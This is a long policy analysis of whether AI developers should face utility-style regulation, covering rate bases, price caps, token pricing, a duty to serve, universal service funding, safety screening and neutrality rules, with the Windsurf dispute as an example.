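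The effect disappears if the allowed return only matches what investors require, and economists disagree about how much it has mattered in practice. Commissions also review large investments and can refuse to count wasteful ones when setting prices. Such reviews are harder when demand is growing as unpredictably as demand for AI.

Anthropic has mostly rented its computing power so far, so a traditional rate base might have been small compared with its sales. That is changing under a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which other companies will provide and manage data centers and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The lease payments come to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the leases as rent, on which Anthropic would earn no return, or as capital,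 on which it would. Counting them as capital would give Anthropic another reason to lease more.

The regulator would also have to decide how quickly to write off the chips. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, partly because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two or three years was more realistic. An older chip can often still run cheaper models after it is no longer good enough to train the best ones, so its useful life depends on how the company uses it.

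The choice noticeably affects prices. If the $20 billion rate base in the Anthropic example consisted entirely of new chips, customers would pay $1 billion a quarter in depreciation over a five-year life and about $1.7 billion over a three-year life, a difference of about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Slower write-offs keep today's prices down but can leave later customers paying for obsolete equipment. American telephone regulators had this problem in the early 1980s. They had kept rates low partly by writing off equipment slowly, so old equipment still had a high value in the companies' accounts.

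### What would the regulator price?

After calculating a total, the regulator would need to turn it into prices for something customers buy. Tokens are the obvious unit because developers already count them, but a token varies much more than a gallon of water does.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Output costs $80 per million tokens in fast mode. Input that the system has already processed and stored costs $0.20 per million tokens (*Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). The model's most expensive tokens therefore cost 400 times as much as its cheapest.

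Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the same document can produce a higher count at one company than at another. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic's filing does not give the number of tokens it processed or the revenue and cost per token. They want US securities regulators to require those figures and a common definition of a token, as the regulators already require oil producers to report output, prices and costs in standard terms. Strauss and O'Reilly are trying to protect investors, but a price regulator would need the same information.

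Even a standard token would not represent a standard amount of work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that models needed 43 million tokens to reach a benchmark result in April 2025 and about 5 million to match it in December. A limit on the price per token could therefore penalize the more efficient model. Suppose one model finishes a job in 50,000 output tokens at $20 per million, and another finishes it in 10,000 at $40 per million. The second model does the job for $0.40 instead of $1.00, but a cap of $20 per million would ban its price.

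Charging for finished work would avoid this problem and fit Friar's view that customers don't want tokens for their own sake. But the regulator would have to define thousands of tasks and decide when a model had completed them. Such a price is also hard to measure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tried to estimate how the cost of a completed task had changed, but could not establish that the quality-adjusted cost had fallen. Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to earlier months.

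A regulator would also have to divide the cost of training among customers, because one model can serve chatbot subscribers, programmers and companies that buy access through a cloud provider. If a model cost $3 billion to train, and subscribers used 75 percent of its tokens but provided 40 percent of its revenue, their share would be $2.25 billion by tokens or $1.2 billion by revenue. Both methods are reasonable, and there is no economically correct choice between them, because the company would have had to train the model to serve either group alone. Electricity commissions face similar disputes over the cost of a shared grid, but AI companies usually gain new kinds of customers more often than grids do, sometimes within months.

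### Price caps and falling costs

The main alternative is a price cap, which limits prices directly without recalculating the company's costs every year. A common formula is:

next year's maximum price = this year's maximum price × (1 + inflation − X)

X is how much faster the regulator expects the company's efficiency to grow than that of the economy as a whole. Britain used this method for British Telecom from 1984, with X initially at 3 percent, and the FCC adopted price caps for AT&T in 1989. If the company cuts its costs faster than expected, it keeps the savings until the next review. It therefore has less reason to overbuild than under cost-of-service regulation, but it also has a reason to save money by lowering quality. An AI developer could give a model less time to reason, or quietly replace it with a cheaper version, and customers might not notice.

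Choosing X would be very hard because researchers disagree about how fast AI prices are falling. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices from February 2024 to August 2026 with models' benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price of the same model fell by about 7 percent a year. After adjusting for newer models' higher quality, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with an error range of about 10 to 59 percent.

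Other estimates are much higher because they track the lowest price of reaching a fixed standard. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that AI was getting 13 times cheaper each year. An earlier Epoch AI study found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the standard.

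These differences would greatly affect a cap. The table shows what a maximum price of $10 would become after two years with no inflation if the regulator based X on each estimate.

| What the estimate follows | Fall in one year | A $10 price after two years |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the same model | 7% | $8.69 |
| List prices adjusted for quality | 40% | $3.61 |
| Cheapest price for a given performance | 80–90% | $0.10–$0.40 |
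| Cost of a given task, using the cheapest model that can do it | 92% | $0.06 |

A cap based on the first row would hardly restrict anyone, while one based on the last could bankrupt a developer that had not found the same savings. The higher estimates also apply to customers who still want the same quality and switch to whichever model supplies it most cheaply, but many customers want the newest model. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls.

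Prices also fall irregularly. Zhu found that half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, two months when new models appeared, and that quality-adjusted prices did not fall from January to July 2026. They may have fallen since. Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less than the previous version, and *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes continuing price wars. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8 and $40 (*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). A cap that fell at a steady rate would be too high after some releases and too low between others.

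New models create another difficulty. If the cap covered only existing models, a developer could avoid it by releasing a slightly different one under a new name. If it covered new models too, the regulator would have to decide how much more a better model could cost. Zhu's results suggest that benchmark scores are an unreliable basis for this decision. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models but substantially changed the estimated fall in prices.

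Past prices may not be a good guide to future ones either. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the median input price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $0.50 in early 2026. But *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that developers with spare capacity have been selling below cost to win customers, so the decline may not last. Anthropic's accounts give only limited support for the claim of below-cost selling. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, though the accounts do not show whether every product covers its own costs.

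### Scarcity and supply

Controlling some prices could be justified even without a perfect formula. A company with little competition can make more money by selling less at a higher price. A cap between its cost and that price would help its customers and could even increase sales, because the company would no longer gain by holding back supply. The argument is strongest for a developer whose customers could not easily switch, or one that stayed far ahead of its competitors.

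Altman worries that a different problem, a shortage of computing power, could leave AI to the rich. Computing power appears to be scarce, judging from Anthropic's accounts. The company bought $5.0 billion of it under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and says this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its longer contracts.

A price cap would not relieve that kind of shortage. Suppose developers can supply 80 units of AI, and customers want 80 at $40 each. If a regulator cuts the price to $20, customers might want 150, but developers could still supply only 80. They would have to use waiting lists or usage limits, or choose which customers to serve. A regulator could set priorities, perhaps putting hospitals first, but that is the sort of central planning Altman said almost always goes badly. Lower prices would also leave developers with less money to build data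 centers.

Some evidence supports his preferred answer, more supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

But extra supply may not reach everyone. Altman also expects some customers to spend billions of dollars on a single problem, and they could outbid ordinary users for much of the new capacity. Ordinary AI could then become very cheap while the best models, working for long periods on hard problems, remained affordable only to the rich. A cap on all AI prices would be a poor remedy, because the biggest spenders would benefit from it too. Subsidizing access for poorer users would help them more directly.

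Utility regulation could help Altman pay for infrastructure before it earns revenue. A regulated electricity company can raise money more cheaply for a new power station because its customers are likely to pay for it for decades. If a regulator treated AI data centers the same way, the overbuilding that Averch and Johnson described would increase supply, but customers would have to pay for any data centers that turned out to be unnecessary. Economists still argue about how much this arrangement lowered electricity prices.

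### Published prices and equal terms

Few people have called for a regulator to set AI rates. Vipra and Korinek came close in 2023, when they suggested that leading developers might need utility-style rules on price. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that regulators have sometimes set rates, but they recommend lighter rules for AI: equal access at several layers and, for cloud computing, uniform public prices.

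Narechania and Sitaraman take the published tariff as their model. Railroads and telephone companies had to file their prices with a regulator and charge every customer the filed price. They point out that a right of access does little without some rule on price, because a company could grant access but charge an unwanted customer a price the customer could not afford.

AI developers already publish list prices, so a tariff rule would mainly affect private contracts, which large customers are well placed to negotiate. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers provided 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the previous year, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices for new models together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

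A ban on unjustified price differences would be more flexible than a single tariff. A developer could still offer a discount for slower processing, which lets it use spare capacity, or for a large order that costs less to serve. But if it charged one startup $40 per million tokens and a similar startup $30, it would have to explain why. The regulator could judge the explanation without calculating a rate base or deciding how long a chip lasts.

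Even these rules could raise some prices. A developer that had to offer every discount to all similar customers might offer fewer discounts. Public prices also make it easier for a few large sellers to match each other's prices instead of competing. Partly for this reason, the FCC decided in 1996 to stop long-distance telephone companies from filing most of their tariffs. Since OpenAI and Anthropic now have identical list prices for their leading models, private discounts may be an important part of the competition between them. A rule that banned unfair price differences but let companies keep their contracts confidential from everyone except the regulator would carry less of this risk.

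A legislature could also control prices only for a developer that gained lasting market power, which would avoid a rate case for every new model. The FCC took a similar approach in 1980, when it began relaxing its rules for smaller long-distance companies but continued to regulate AT&T's rates closely because AT&T was dominant. However, the FCC classified AT&T as dominant in long-distance service until 1995, long after strong rivals had appeared. An AI regulator would have to recognize a change of leader much faster.

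## Would AI companies have to serve everyone?

Utility law usually adds a duty to serve, because a fair price does not help a customer the company refuses to supply. For telephone service, Congress also created subsidies for people who could not afford a line or lived where a line cost too much to build.

The case for similar rules for AI depends on how much people need it and whether a company can safely serve everyone when its product could help some of them write malicious software or develop a weapon.

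### Do people need AI yet?

American law already has a test for deciding which communications services deserve universal support. Under section 254 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, universal service is an "evolving level" of telecommunications services that the FCC must redefine periodically. According to the text in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the FCC has to consider how far a service meets four criteria:

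- It is essential to education, public health or public safety.
- A substantial majority of residential customers have chosen to subscribe to it.
- Telecommunications carriers are deploying it in public networks.
- It is consistent with the public interest, convenience and necessity.

The FCC could not simply add chatbots to its general list, because the list covers only telecommunications services. But the test works reasonably well for AI, apart from the criterion about carriers.

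Take-up is the easiest part of the test to measure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults. In that survey, 51 percent did not use chatbots at all and 24 percent used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*. When Congress wrote the test, about 94 percent of American households had a telephone.

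Six in ten people who didn't use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third said not knowing how was. Only 21 percent thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If all of them did, about 60 percent of adults would be using chatbots by early 2027, a majority but perhaps not a substantial one.

Use may be growing faster than that. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. The March figure is far below Pew's February figure for daily use, so the two polls evidently measure different things, but the growth within a single poll is still informative.

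The result also depends on what counts as using AI. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results. If those readers count, a clear majority of adults already use AI, but the test refers to customers' market choices, and few people chose to subscribe to search summaries.

Lawyers could disagree about how strictly to apply the take-up criterion. The statute requires the FCC only to consider it, but the website Oyez describes it as a condition of funding in its summary of a 2025 Supreme Court ruling. If it is a condition, AI did not meet it in February.

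The best evidence that people depend on AI comes from work, which is not on the statute's list of education, health and safety. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 52 percent of American workers used AI at work in the second quarter, including 15 percent who used it daily. But many people who use a tool could work without it. In February, frequent users told the polling company Gallup that AI made them more productive, but Gallup found only limited evidence that it had fundamentally changed how organizations work.

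People who now avoid AI by choice could lose that choice without anyone deciding that AI is essential. This would happen if employers expected applicants to use it, or if a government agency accepted questions only through a chatbot. Something similar happened with internet access once employers moved job applications online.

### "You have to use it"

Altman made a much stronger claim on September 2, 2026, in a conversation with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick before G20 representatives. IANS reported him saying that governments could choose their own regulations and decide whether to build or rent data centers, but that using AI was "not negotiable. You have to use it." Nvidia head Jensen Huang told the same meeting that countries should treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*.

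Both men were talking about countries, and both sell the technology they were recommending. A country that shut out AI might well lose economic growth even if each of its citizens could manage without a chatbot. But individuals can still switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini, or do without all of them, as half of American adults did in February. A household that loses its electricity supply usually can't switch to another or do without.

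In March, Altman described real dependence on AI as still to come. He suggested watching for when the chief executive of a major company, a president or a Nobel Prize-winning scientist could not do the job without relying heavily on AI. He thought this might take a little longer, "but probably not a lot longer," according to Rev's transcript.

The day after Altman's G20 remarks, several AI services failed at once. Anthropic's status page showed an outage from 9:26 a.m. to 12:23 p.m. US Eastern Time (Cornelißen, 2026, *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*). It affected the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's coding tool and the interface through which other businesses use its models. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (Monitor, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had trouble from 10:43 a.m. to 12:55 p.m., and that users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, reported problems for about two hours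 from 9:45 a.m. So the problems with all three overlapped for about an hour. Users also complained about Google's Gemini (Lyon, 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*).

Cornelißen points out that programmers who relied on AI agents that morning couldn't switch, because the obvious alternatives had failed too. This weakens the reply that customers can always go elsewhere. But Monitor, a Slovenian computer magazine, remarked that the world had surprisingly not stopped. A nationwide power cut of the same length would have stopped trains and closed shops. Still, we can learn little from a three-hour outage about what would happen if a company lost its AI tools for a month.

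Outages also seem to be getting more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by Ookla, which collects users' reports of service problems. Ookla counted a disruption day for a service whenever reports about it exceeded ten times its daily median. The count across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

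Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and some of that increase may reflect its growth. Ookla used one median for the whole period, so a service that gained many users would generate more reports in the later months even if it failed no more often. Still, the standard for electricity is much higher. The average American customer loses power for about two hours a year, not counting major storms and similar events, according to the US Energy Information Administration, while Anthropic's customers lost service for longer than that in one morning.

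### What the duty contains

An electricity company with a duty to serve still has some control over whom it supplies. It can ask for a deposit and refuse to connect a house with dangerous wiring. It can also disconnect someone who doesn't pay, but usually only after giving written notice and a chance to dispute the bill. Many states also restrict disconnection in very cold weather. The company must plan enough capacity to meet expected demand, and it can't stop serving a town that becomes unprofitable without the regulator's permission.

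Most of these protections come from statutes and commission rules. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility in Memphis had violated the Constitution by cutting off customers without telling them how to dispute their bills. But in 1974 it had refused to extend the same constitutional protection to customers of a privately owned electricity company. An AI company's customers would therefore need a statute or a contract for a right to notice.

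A utility normally accepts the duty to serve everyone in return for being the only supplier in its territory. AI developers have no territories, so a legislature would have to decide whether each developer must accept every customer or whether it is enough for every customer to have at least one developer that will. Texas faced a similar problem because most households there choose among competing electricity sellers. If a seller fails, its customers move to a "provider of last resort" that the state designated in advance. Switching would be harder for AI customers because software that works well with one model may need new instructions and testing before it works with another.

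Continuity of service is also harder to define for AI. Electricity stays the same when a company replaces a power station, but customers notice when a developer replaces a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after many users complained. Keeping every old model available forever would use chips that could run better models. A minimum notice period would be more practical, and Anthropic already promises its business customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

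Altman gave a good reason for such rules at the March summit, when he said that companies and governments "need to be able to depend on companies like ours." A business can't safely build on a service that might disappear next week, so a promise of continued service could attract customers as well as protect them.

A duty to serve everyone would be hardest to meet when computing power is short. Altman described large Indian companies asking how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it. Reserving capacity gives a customer dependable service but leaves less for everyone else. Electricity companies prepare for shortages with plans that regulators can review and that usually protect hospitals and emergency services. AI developers set their own limits. Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions in August 2025, partly because a few customers were running its coding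 tool around the clock. A regulator could require developers to publish their rules for shortages and give notice of changes without deciding which uses deserve priority.

### Who would pay for universal service?

A right to buy AI is of little use to someone who can't afford it. American telephone policy long dealt with this by making some customers pay more so that others could pay less. As Judge Clement (2026), in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, explains, Congress replaced these hidden subsidies with explicit payments in 1996. Telephone companies now pay into the Universal Service Fund, which supports four programs:

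- Lifeline usually takes $9.25 a month off a low-income customer's bill.
- The High Cost program pays carriers to serve rural and other expensive areas.
- E-Rate gives schools and libraries discounts.
- The Rural Health program helps hospitals and clinics pay for communications, including telemedicine.

Each quarter the FCC sets the rate that carriers must pay:

contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the carriers' projected revenue

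For the last quarter of 2025, the fund projected expenses of $2.25 billion, and the FCC proposed charging carriers 38.1 percent of their assessed revenue, which implies about $5.9 billion in such revenue. A carrier with $10 million in assessed revenue would have owed $3.81 million. Most carriers pass the cost on to their customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

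The rate is so high because it applies only to revenue from interstate and international voice calls, which has shrunk as people have moved to mobile data and messaging. USAC (2026), the nonprofit company that administers the fund, announced a proposed rate of 42.0 percent for the last quarter of 2026. The rate will reach a record 48.3 percent in the first quarter of 2027, according to Neenan (2026). The fund also helps pay for internet service, so callers in effect subsidize a service that has replaced many of their calls.

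Opponents argued that this system was unconstitutional because Congress had given the FCC power to tax without enough guidance. The Supreme Court upheld it in June 2025 by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the FCC must collect an amount "sufficient" for the programs and no more, and that the statute describes whom and what the programs should support. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress had set neither a tax rate nor a limit on the total, so the FCC could decide how much to collect.

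The majority did not decide whether Congress gave enough guidance in two provisions on extra services for schools, libraries and health care providers. These provisions matter for AI because one of them covers "information services" as well as telecommunications. If the FCC tried to fund AI in classrooms under current law, it would probably rely on them, and opponents could argue that Congress gave too little guidance.

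The fund also faces a legal dispute over its administrator, USAC, a company that has run it for nearly 30 years. On October 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FCC had broken the law by creating USAC without specific permission from Congress, and it canceled the rate for the last quarter of 2025. The decision directly affects only that rate, but Lide and Stokes (2026) warn in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* that its reasoning undermines USAC's legal basis. Consumer groups plan to challenge the ruling, according to Neenan. If Congress wanted a similar fund for AI, it could avoid much of this litigation by creating the administrator itself and setting a maximum levy.

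Such a fund could start with a much lower rate than the telephone fund. If the government gave 20 million low-income households the same $9.25 a month toward an AI subscription, it would cost about $2.2 billion a year. If AI companies had $100 billion in American revenue, a levy of 2.2 percent would cover that. Companies would probably pass at least some of the levy on to their customers, so a clerk's employer or a small software firm would help pay for someone else's subscription.

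It is less clear what a subsidy for AI should pay for. AI developers don't have to run a wire to each farm, so serving a rural customer costs them about the same as serving an urban one. A rural household without AI is more likely to need a better internet connection than help paying for AI, and existing programs already support connections. Free chatbots give poorer customers basic access, but running the most capable models for long periods can cost far more than the $9.25 a month that the federal Lifeline program generally provides toward phone or internet service.

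The telephone statute aims for rural services and prices that are "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. An equivalent rule for AI would have to define how far a free or subsidized model could fall behind the best one. The rule would need regular updates, since a model that was good enough in January might be badly outdated by December. Because most non-users say they are not interested, a subsidy might mainly go to people who already use AI. For now, support for particular schools, libraries and clinics seems easier to justify than a payment to every poor household.

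A government could also buy access for its whole population. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Altman and Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had discussed giving every British resident ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, at a cost of up to £2 billion. That would have been about £29 a person, compared with about £240 for a year's subscription. The idea did not get far. Such a deal would have provided wide access without imposing a duty on OpenAI, but it would have used public money to strengthen one company against its rivals.

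### How AI companies choose their customers

AI developers are open to the public roughly the way a shop is. Almost anyone in a supported country can open an account, but only on the developer's terms, and the developer can usually close it.

AI developers' usage policies ban fraud, child sexual abuse, weapons development and some legal activities. Since 2024, OpenAI has regularly published reports about accounts it banned for running scams or covert influence campaigns. Developers also restrict access by age and location. Anthropic has required users of its chatbot to be at least 18, while OpenAI has accepted teenagers from the age of 13 with a parent's permission. Neither has offered its service in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies elsewhere whose majority owners are in China or another unsupported region. Developers have also cut off business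 rivals, though this is more a question of competition than of universal access.

A duty to serve would allow some of these limits. An electricity company doesn't sign contracts with children either, and a duty under American law would not require OpenAI to supply people in China. But a utility couldn't normally close an account without giving a reason, or because it disliked a customer's lawful business.

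Anthropic's latest release goes further by offering the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for it. A hospital's security team might therefore get help from Mythos that Fable would refuse them.

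Anthropic's rules for access to its models resemble a pharmacy's more than a power company's. Anyone can buy aspirin, but stronger drugs require a prescription. Public law determines which drugs need a prescription and who may prescribe them, whereas Anthropic itself decides who qualifies for Mythos, and an applicant it rejects may have no one else to ask.

Governments can interrupt the service too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, even though the president's June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

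Customers lost those models for 19 days, far longer than in the September outage. A duty to serve would not have helped them, because a company can't be required to supply what the government has ordered it to withdraw. A law meant to guarantee continuous service would also have to limit the government, for example by requiring it to give reasons and allow a transition period unless the danger was immediate.

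### Can a company serve everyone safely?

An electricity company rarely asks what its customers want power for, and it can learn little from the meter about whether it is supplying a hospital or a workshop that makes illegal guns. The public expects the police to deal with the guns. An AI developer, by contrast, receives dangerous requests in words that its systems can check, and its answers might supply the knowledge or code that the customer lacks.

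Ridyard (2026), responding to Altman's comparison in *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, points out that electricity has safety rules. But those rules mainly prevent fires and shocks, and don't require the electricity company to judge a customer's intentions.

Railroads in the United States are common carriers, so they must carry toxic chemicals for customers who make a reasonable request. In 2009 the federal railroad regulator ruled that Union Pacific had to quote prices for carrying chlorine from Utah to Texas and Louisiana. The company had objected that a leak could be catastrophic and that the buyers had closer suppliers. Federal agencies set the safety rules for such shipments, and a railroad can't refuse one that complies just because it would prefer less risk.

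Telephone companies have faced the problem of criminal customers. A California court held in 1942 that a telephone company could not refuse service just because it believed the customer would help others break gambling laws. In 1966 the state's highest court rejected a rule that made companies disconnect a telephone when the police said a bookmaker was using it, because the rule gave customers too little protection. The police would first have to show probable cause to an impartial authority, and the customer would have to get a prompt chance to respond.

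These cases suggest a compromise in which AI developers would have to accept anyone for lawful uses, subject to published safety exceptions and a right of appeal. It helps that a developer can refuse one request without refusing the customer. A chatbot can refuse to give someone instructions for making nerve gas and still help them write a cover letter. An electricity company, by contrast, can't supply power for a customer's kettle without also supplying it for their illegal workshop.

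Lawfulness alone would be a poor test of which requests an AI company must serve. It is generally legal to ask how a virus spreads between people, and each step toward a dangerous experiment may look like ordinary research. By the time a customer has clearly broken the law, the company may already have helped. The safety exceptions would therefore have to cover some lawful requests, so companies would also refuse a few legitimate researchers.

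If developers could add to those exceptions anything they considered unsafe, they could avoid the duty whenever it became inconvenient. If a regulator had to approve every change, a developer might have to wait months to block a newly discovered form of attack. The public doesn't have much faith in either. In Pew's survey, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

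One workable arrangement would let developers make exceptions without prior approval but require them to file each one with a regulator, which could strike down any that did not address a specific and serious danger. Exceptions for biological weapons or attacks on computer networks would easily pass, but one for "harm to our reputation" would be struck down. The regulator would also have to avoid dictating what a model writes, because free speech is protected.

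Users would need a way to appeal even if the rules were good. Suppose a service has 900 million users, 9,000 of whom are seeking dangerous help, and its detection system catches 99 percent of those 9,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 8,910 dangerous users and about 900,000 innocent ones, so about 99 percent of flagged users would have done nothing wrong. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a company screens many users for a rare danger. Closing every flagged account without human review would be unfair, and reviewing them all would be expensive.

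A developer could reduce the burden by matching its response to the danger. It could block a single answer without a formal process, since the user can rephrase the question or try another service. Suspending a business account that 200 people depend on should require a reason and a quick review by a person. In an emergency, the developer could suspend the account first and hear an appeal later, much as a gas company can shut off a leaking pipe without notice. It might also have to withhold some details, because telling an attacker exactly what triggered the suspension would make the next attempt easier.

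A duty to serve everyone would defeat the purpose of restricting models such as Mythos, but a company could still be required to treat qualified applicants alike. Anthropic could publish its criteria, decide within a fixed time and explain its refusals, so that a small clinic had the same chance as a large drug company with similar safeguards. An outside body could hear appeals, though it would need experts who could judge a laboratory's security.

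This compromise would handle disputes about billing, mistaken bans and unexplained refusals fairly well. It would work much less well where the danger is severe and the evidence uncertain. Wrongly refusing a biologist might delay useful research, but wrongly accepting an attacker might lead to many deaths, and an appeal can correct only the first mistake. A legislature that imposed the duty would also have to decide who is liable when the law has made a developer accept an attacker as a customer. Excusing the developer completely would remove one of its reasons to look for misuse.

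## Should model providers have to treat rival customers equally?

A neutrality rule would require less of an AI company than a duty to serve everyone. The company could still set its own terms, but it would need a good reason to offer different terms to similar customers. Most supporters want the rule to protect businesses that build products on AI models. These businesses buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Many of these businesses compete with the company that supplies the model.

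Anthropic sells its Claude models to companies that make coding tools, and it also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI and Google have coding products too. A model developer can also invest in some of its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan note that OpenAI's Startup Fund has invested in Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models among others. OpenAI therefore has a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal startups, though Ramzanali and Rajan don't accuse it of doing so.

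The same conflict can arise when a customer gets a new owner. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, give the example of Cursor, the leading independent AI coding company, whose users can choose among many developers' models. By May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, had signaled that it would probably buy Cursor. After such a deal, Cursor would have a reason to steer its users toward xAI's models, and xAI would have a reason to give Cursor better terms than it gives Cursor's rivals.

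A developer could harm a customer without cutting it off, by answering its requests more slowly, setting lower usage limits or releasing new models to its own products first. The customer might never find out, since slow answers can also come from a busy data center.

### The Windsurf case

The best-known dispute involves Windsurf, a startup that moved into AI coding in 2022 and had annualized revenue of $100 million by April 2025. Its default model was a version of Claude. News outlets reported that April that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and in early May that the two companies had agreed.

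Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off nearly all the capacity it sold Windsurf directly for two recent generations of Claude. In a June 3 announcement, Windsurf said it had been given less than a week's notice and had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity" (Cognition, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025; Cognition later became Windsurf's owner). Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models, but not enough. It stopped offering the affected models to free users unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts, and it cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

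An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships." On June 5 Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a technology conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also cited a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that, as far as was publicly known, Windsurf was still an independent company.

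Ramzanali and Rajan see another motive in Windsurf's competition with Claude Code. They report that some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other leaders. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. On July 16, two days after news of Cognition's purchase, Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

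This sequence fits Kaplan's explanation better than the critics'. Cognition also competed with Claude Code, yet Anthropic supplied Windsurf again once OpenAI was no longer the buyer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic was also adding computing capacity that summer. But even on Kaplan's account, Anthropic cut off a paying customer because of who might own it, and a neutrality rule would require a supplier to justify doing so.

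Anthropic went further in January 2026, when press reports said it had blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer whose own customers included xAI.

### The Vanderbilt proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan published *AI Neutrality* that month, with sample text for a federal law. They adapted the main sentence of that text from the section of the Communications Act of 1934 that bars telephone companies from discriminating unfairly.

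The text would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in price or service between similarly situated customers. This covers discounts and free trials, as well as access, speed, usage limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use. A developer could still sell faster and slower service at different prices, as long as similar customers had the same choice. But if it gave one coding startup a new model in March and made a similar startup wait until June, it would have to explain why.

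The rule applies equally to customers that the developer owns, has invested in or works with as a partner, and to customers that have invested in the developer. The text also bans several specific practices. A developer could not:

- sell access to a model in a bundle with a product that the model doesn't need
- favor affiliated companies when computing power is short
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
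- use confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with it

It would have to publish its prices, its policies on refusing service and its policies on quality, including whose requests get priority.

There are three exceptions. A developer would not have to serve companies controlled by a foreign adversary or named on US sanctions, export-control or security lists. It could comply with other laws and court orders. And it could act against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity and respond to security incidents.

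The text covers any company that offers a foundation model across state or national borders, and any company that controls one. It sets no minimum size, so a five-person startup selling access to a specialized medical model would have the same duties as OpenAI. Its definition of a foundation model is also broad enough to include an email spam filter, because it covers AI software that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs. Drafters could easily replace it with the usual, narrower definition, which the rest of the paper uses. Leaving out a minimum size is a more serious choice. It avoids long disputes about which companies are big enough to regulate, but it burdens companies that have little power over anyone.

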